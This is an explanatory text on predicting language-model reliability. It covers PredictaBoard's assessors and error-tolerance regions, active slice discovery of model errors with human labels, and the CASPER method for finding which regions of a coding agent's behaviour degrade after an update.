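*PredictaBoard* measures how many questions a language model can safely handle, which an AUC does not. A user sets a tolerated error rate, and the assessor accepts only questions whose predicted chance of success is above a threshold. The predictably valid region is the largest share of questions the assessor can accept while the language model's error rate on them stays within the tolerance.

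Take a language model that answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly, and suppose that an assessor sorts the questions from most to least promising:

| Questions accepted | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 4.0% |
| 300 | 280 | 6.7% |
| 600 | 520 | 13.3% |
| 1,000 | 750 | 25.0% |

If these are the only possible thresholds, the region covers 10% of the questions at a 5% tolerance, 30% at a 10% tolerance and 60% at a 20% tolerance. A perfect assessor would accept the 750 correct answers at any tolerance, and slightly more answers if the user allowed some errors.

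Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. They paired each of 41 models with 12 assessors, for 492 pairs in total. Each assessor combined one of four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with one of three standard classifiers. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and tested them on another part.

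Most assessors did little better than guessing, and the best had AUCs near 0.7. The best pairs of language model and assessor still had sizeable reliable regions at an error tolerance of 20%, but this is an easy standard for a language model that is already right 75% of the time. The regions were far smaller at 10%, and they almost vanished for every pair at tolerances stricter than 5%.

These AUCs are well below the 0.84 that Zhou and colleagues report. The assessors differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but even word embeddings reached 0.81 on familiar tasks in their study. MMLU-Pro is a single benchmark with one format, so an assessor can gain less there by recognising where a question comes from. Much of the higher figure may therefore reflect differences between tasks. A company whose customers all ask similar questions would be closer to PredictaBoard's setting.

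The assessors did even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of 5,761 reasoning problems. Different pairs also had the largest regions there, so a developer can't assume that the best assessor for one kind of question will be the best for another.

The size of a region depends on the language model's accuracy as well as the assessor's skill. At an error tolerance of 20%, an assessor that accepts every question has a region of 100% if the model is right on 81% of questions, but no region if the model is right on 79%. Pacchiardi and colleagues combine accuracy and skill deliberately, because a model that always fails would otherwise rank as the most predictable. As with DS-F1, the thresholds are chosen using the test answers, and the researchers show the best of the 492 pairs, so results in practice are likely to be somewhat worse.

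For the best pair at a tolerance of 20%, which used a version of GPT-4o, the researchers looked at the five wrong answers for which the assessor had predicted the highest chance of success. The questions were short, came from several subjects, and many looked straightforward. The five correct answers with the lowest predicted chance were to very long questions, many about law or engineering. The researchers conclude that the assessor's estimates were reasonable and that the failures came from the language model. Another reading is that the assessor relied partly on question length, which is only a rough guide to difficulty.

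People can't easily replace the assessor. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a test in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance, and a study in which people overestimated how well large models would do after seeing some of the models' answers.

### Asking people about the most useful examples

Slice discovery groups a model's errors by a shared feature, whereas an assessor ranks questions without identifying what the questions a model gets wrong have in common. It works on text as well as images. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) begin *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* with a mistake by GPT-5. When they asked it whether London or Montreal is further north and requested a one-word answer, it chose Montreal. It also answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, and both would follow from treating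 colder cities as more northern.

A person can confirm that two errors belong together, but checking thousands is slow. The researchers therefore let a program choose which examples to ask about:

1. Have a person mark a few examples as inside or outside the slice.
2. Train a simple classifier to recognise the slice from a language model's internal numbers for each text.
3. Find the examples about which the classifier is least certain, and ask the person about those.
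4. Retrain the classifier and repeat until the budget runs out.

They tested this on comments from Jigsaw, a public dataset for detecting toxic language, using internal numbers from Llama-3.1-8B. The slices were groups that people had already labelled, such as comments that mention women or Christians, or comments that readers disagreed with. On several slices, the classifier came close to its best accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels. For the "disagree" slice, a small neural network reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 labels.

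The saving depended on the slice and the classifier. A few hundred labels were enough for comments about women or Christians, which share obvious words. A simpler classifier hardly improved on the "disagree" and "sad" slices until it had 1,000 labels. The 85.8% is hard to judge without knowing how common the slice is. If 20% of the comments belonged to it, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time.

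The classifier only identifies which examples belong to the group, so a developer would still have to count the toxicity detector's errors on them. Someone also has to supply the first examples of a slice, so the procedure is better for following up a suspicion, like the one about cold cities, than for finding a weakness nobody has noticed.

### When the model or the prompt changes

A map can go out of date without any change in the questions. Developers replace language models often, and a better average can hide a region that has become worse. Suppose a company tests 100 questions of each of two kinds before and after an update:

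| Questions | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 90% | 80% |
| Arithmetic | 50% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 75% |

The new version is better overall, but a user who relied on the old map would now encounter twice as many errors in contract law. Results on individual questions are a poor warning sign, because language models can give different answers to the same question and a few failures may be chance.

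The ability profiles suggest that such trade-offs are common. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models trained to reason step by step improved at logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. The 32-billion-parameter model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's output answered 74.8% of Zhou and colleagues' questions correctly, compared with 68.3% for the much larger Llama-3.1-405B. Someone who switched to the smaller model for its higher average would probably lose accuracy on questions that require specialised knowledge.

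The demand ratings describe the questions, so a developer can reuse them after updating the model. But the developer has to run the new model on the rated questions and fit the ability profile and the assessor again.

Running every test after every change can be expensive, especially for agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, look for a way to test the most endangered regions first. Their example is an agent that repairs reported faults in software. A repair counts as successful if the program then passes all the tests for that fault. The method has two stages:

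1. Run the old version on all test cases. From its logs, calculate signals such as how often the agent jumps between exploring, editing and testing. Use an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate groupings, to form slices whose members behave alike and mostly succeed or mostly fail.
2. Train a model to predict failure from the signals. After a change, run the new version on a few cases from each slice. Rank the slices by how much the predicted failures have increased, and test the highest-ranked ones fully.

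CASPER's slices had more consistent success rates than those from two standard clustering methods, and the members of a slice were about as similar to each other, or more so. Its ranking also found degraded slices sooner than a random order did, on every dataset and testing budget that Muse and colleagues tried. But a random order is a weak baseline. A developer could also rank slices by the drop in actual success on the same few cases, which requires no logs or failure model.

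The slices are more useful for testing the agent than for deciding whether to trust it with a new fault. They depend on what the agent did while it worked, and one signal compares the files it edited with those in the accepted repair. Neither the agent's actions nor the accepted repair is available before the agent starts, so a user can't tell which slice a new fault will fall into.

Pacchiardi and colleagues name sensitivity to wording as a limit on assessors, since small changes to a prompt can lead the same model to wildly different answers. Demand ratings are unlikely to capture this, because equivalent wordings of a question have much the same demands. If a model answers three of five such wordings correctly, an assessor given only the demands can do no better than forecast a 60% chance of success for each.

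The published profiles were also measured under particular settings. Zhou and colleagues gave the models no general instructions beforehand, asked those without built-in reasoning to think step by step, and mostly switched off the randomness in their answers. A company that adds two pages of instructions to every question is in effect using a different system. It can measure its own profile by testing with those instructions in place, but it has to test again when it edits them. If customers write their own prompts, the company should test several wordings of each question and count the errors across all of them.
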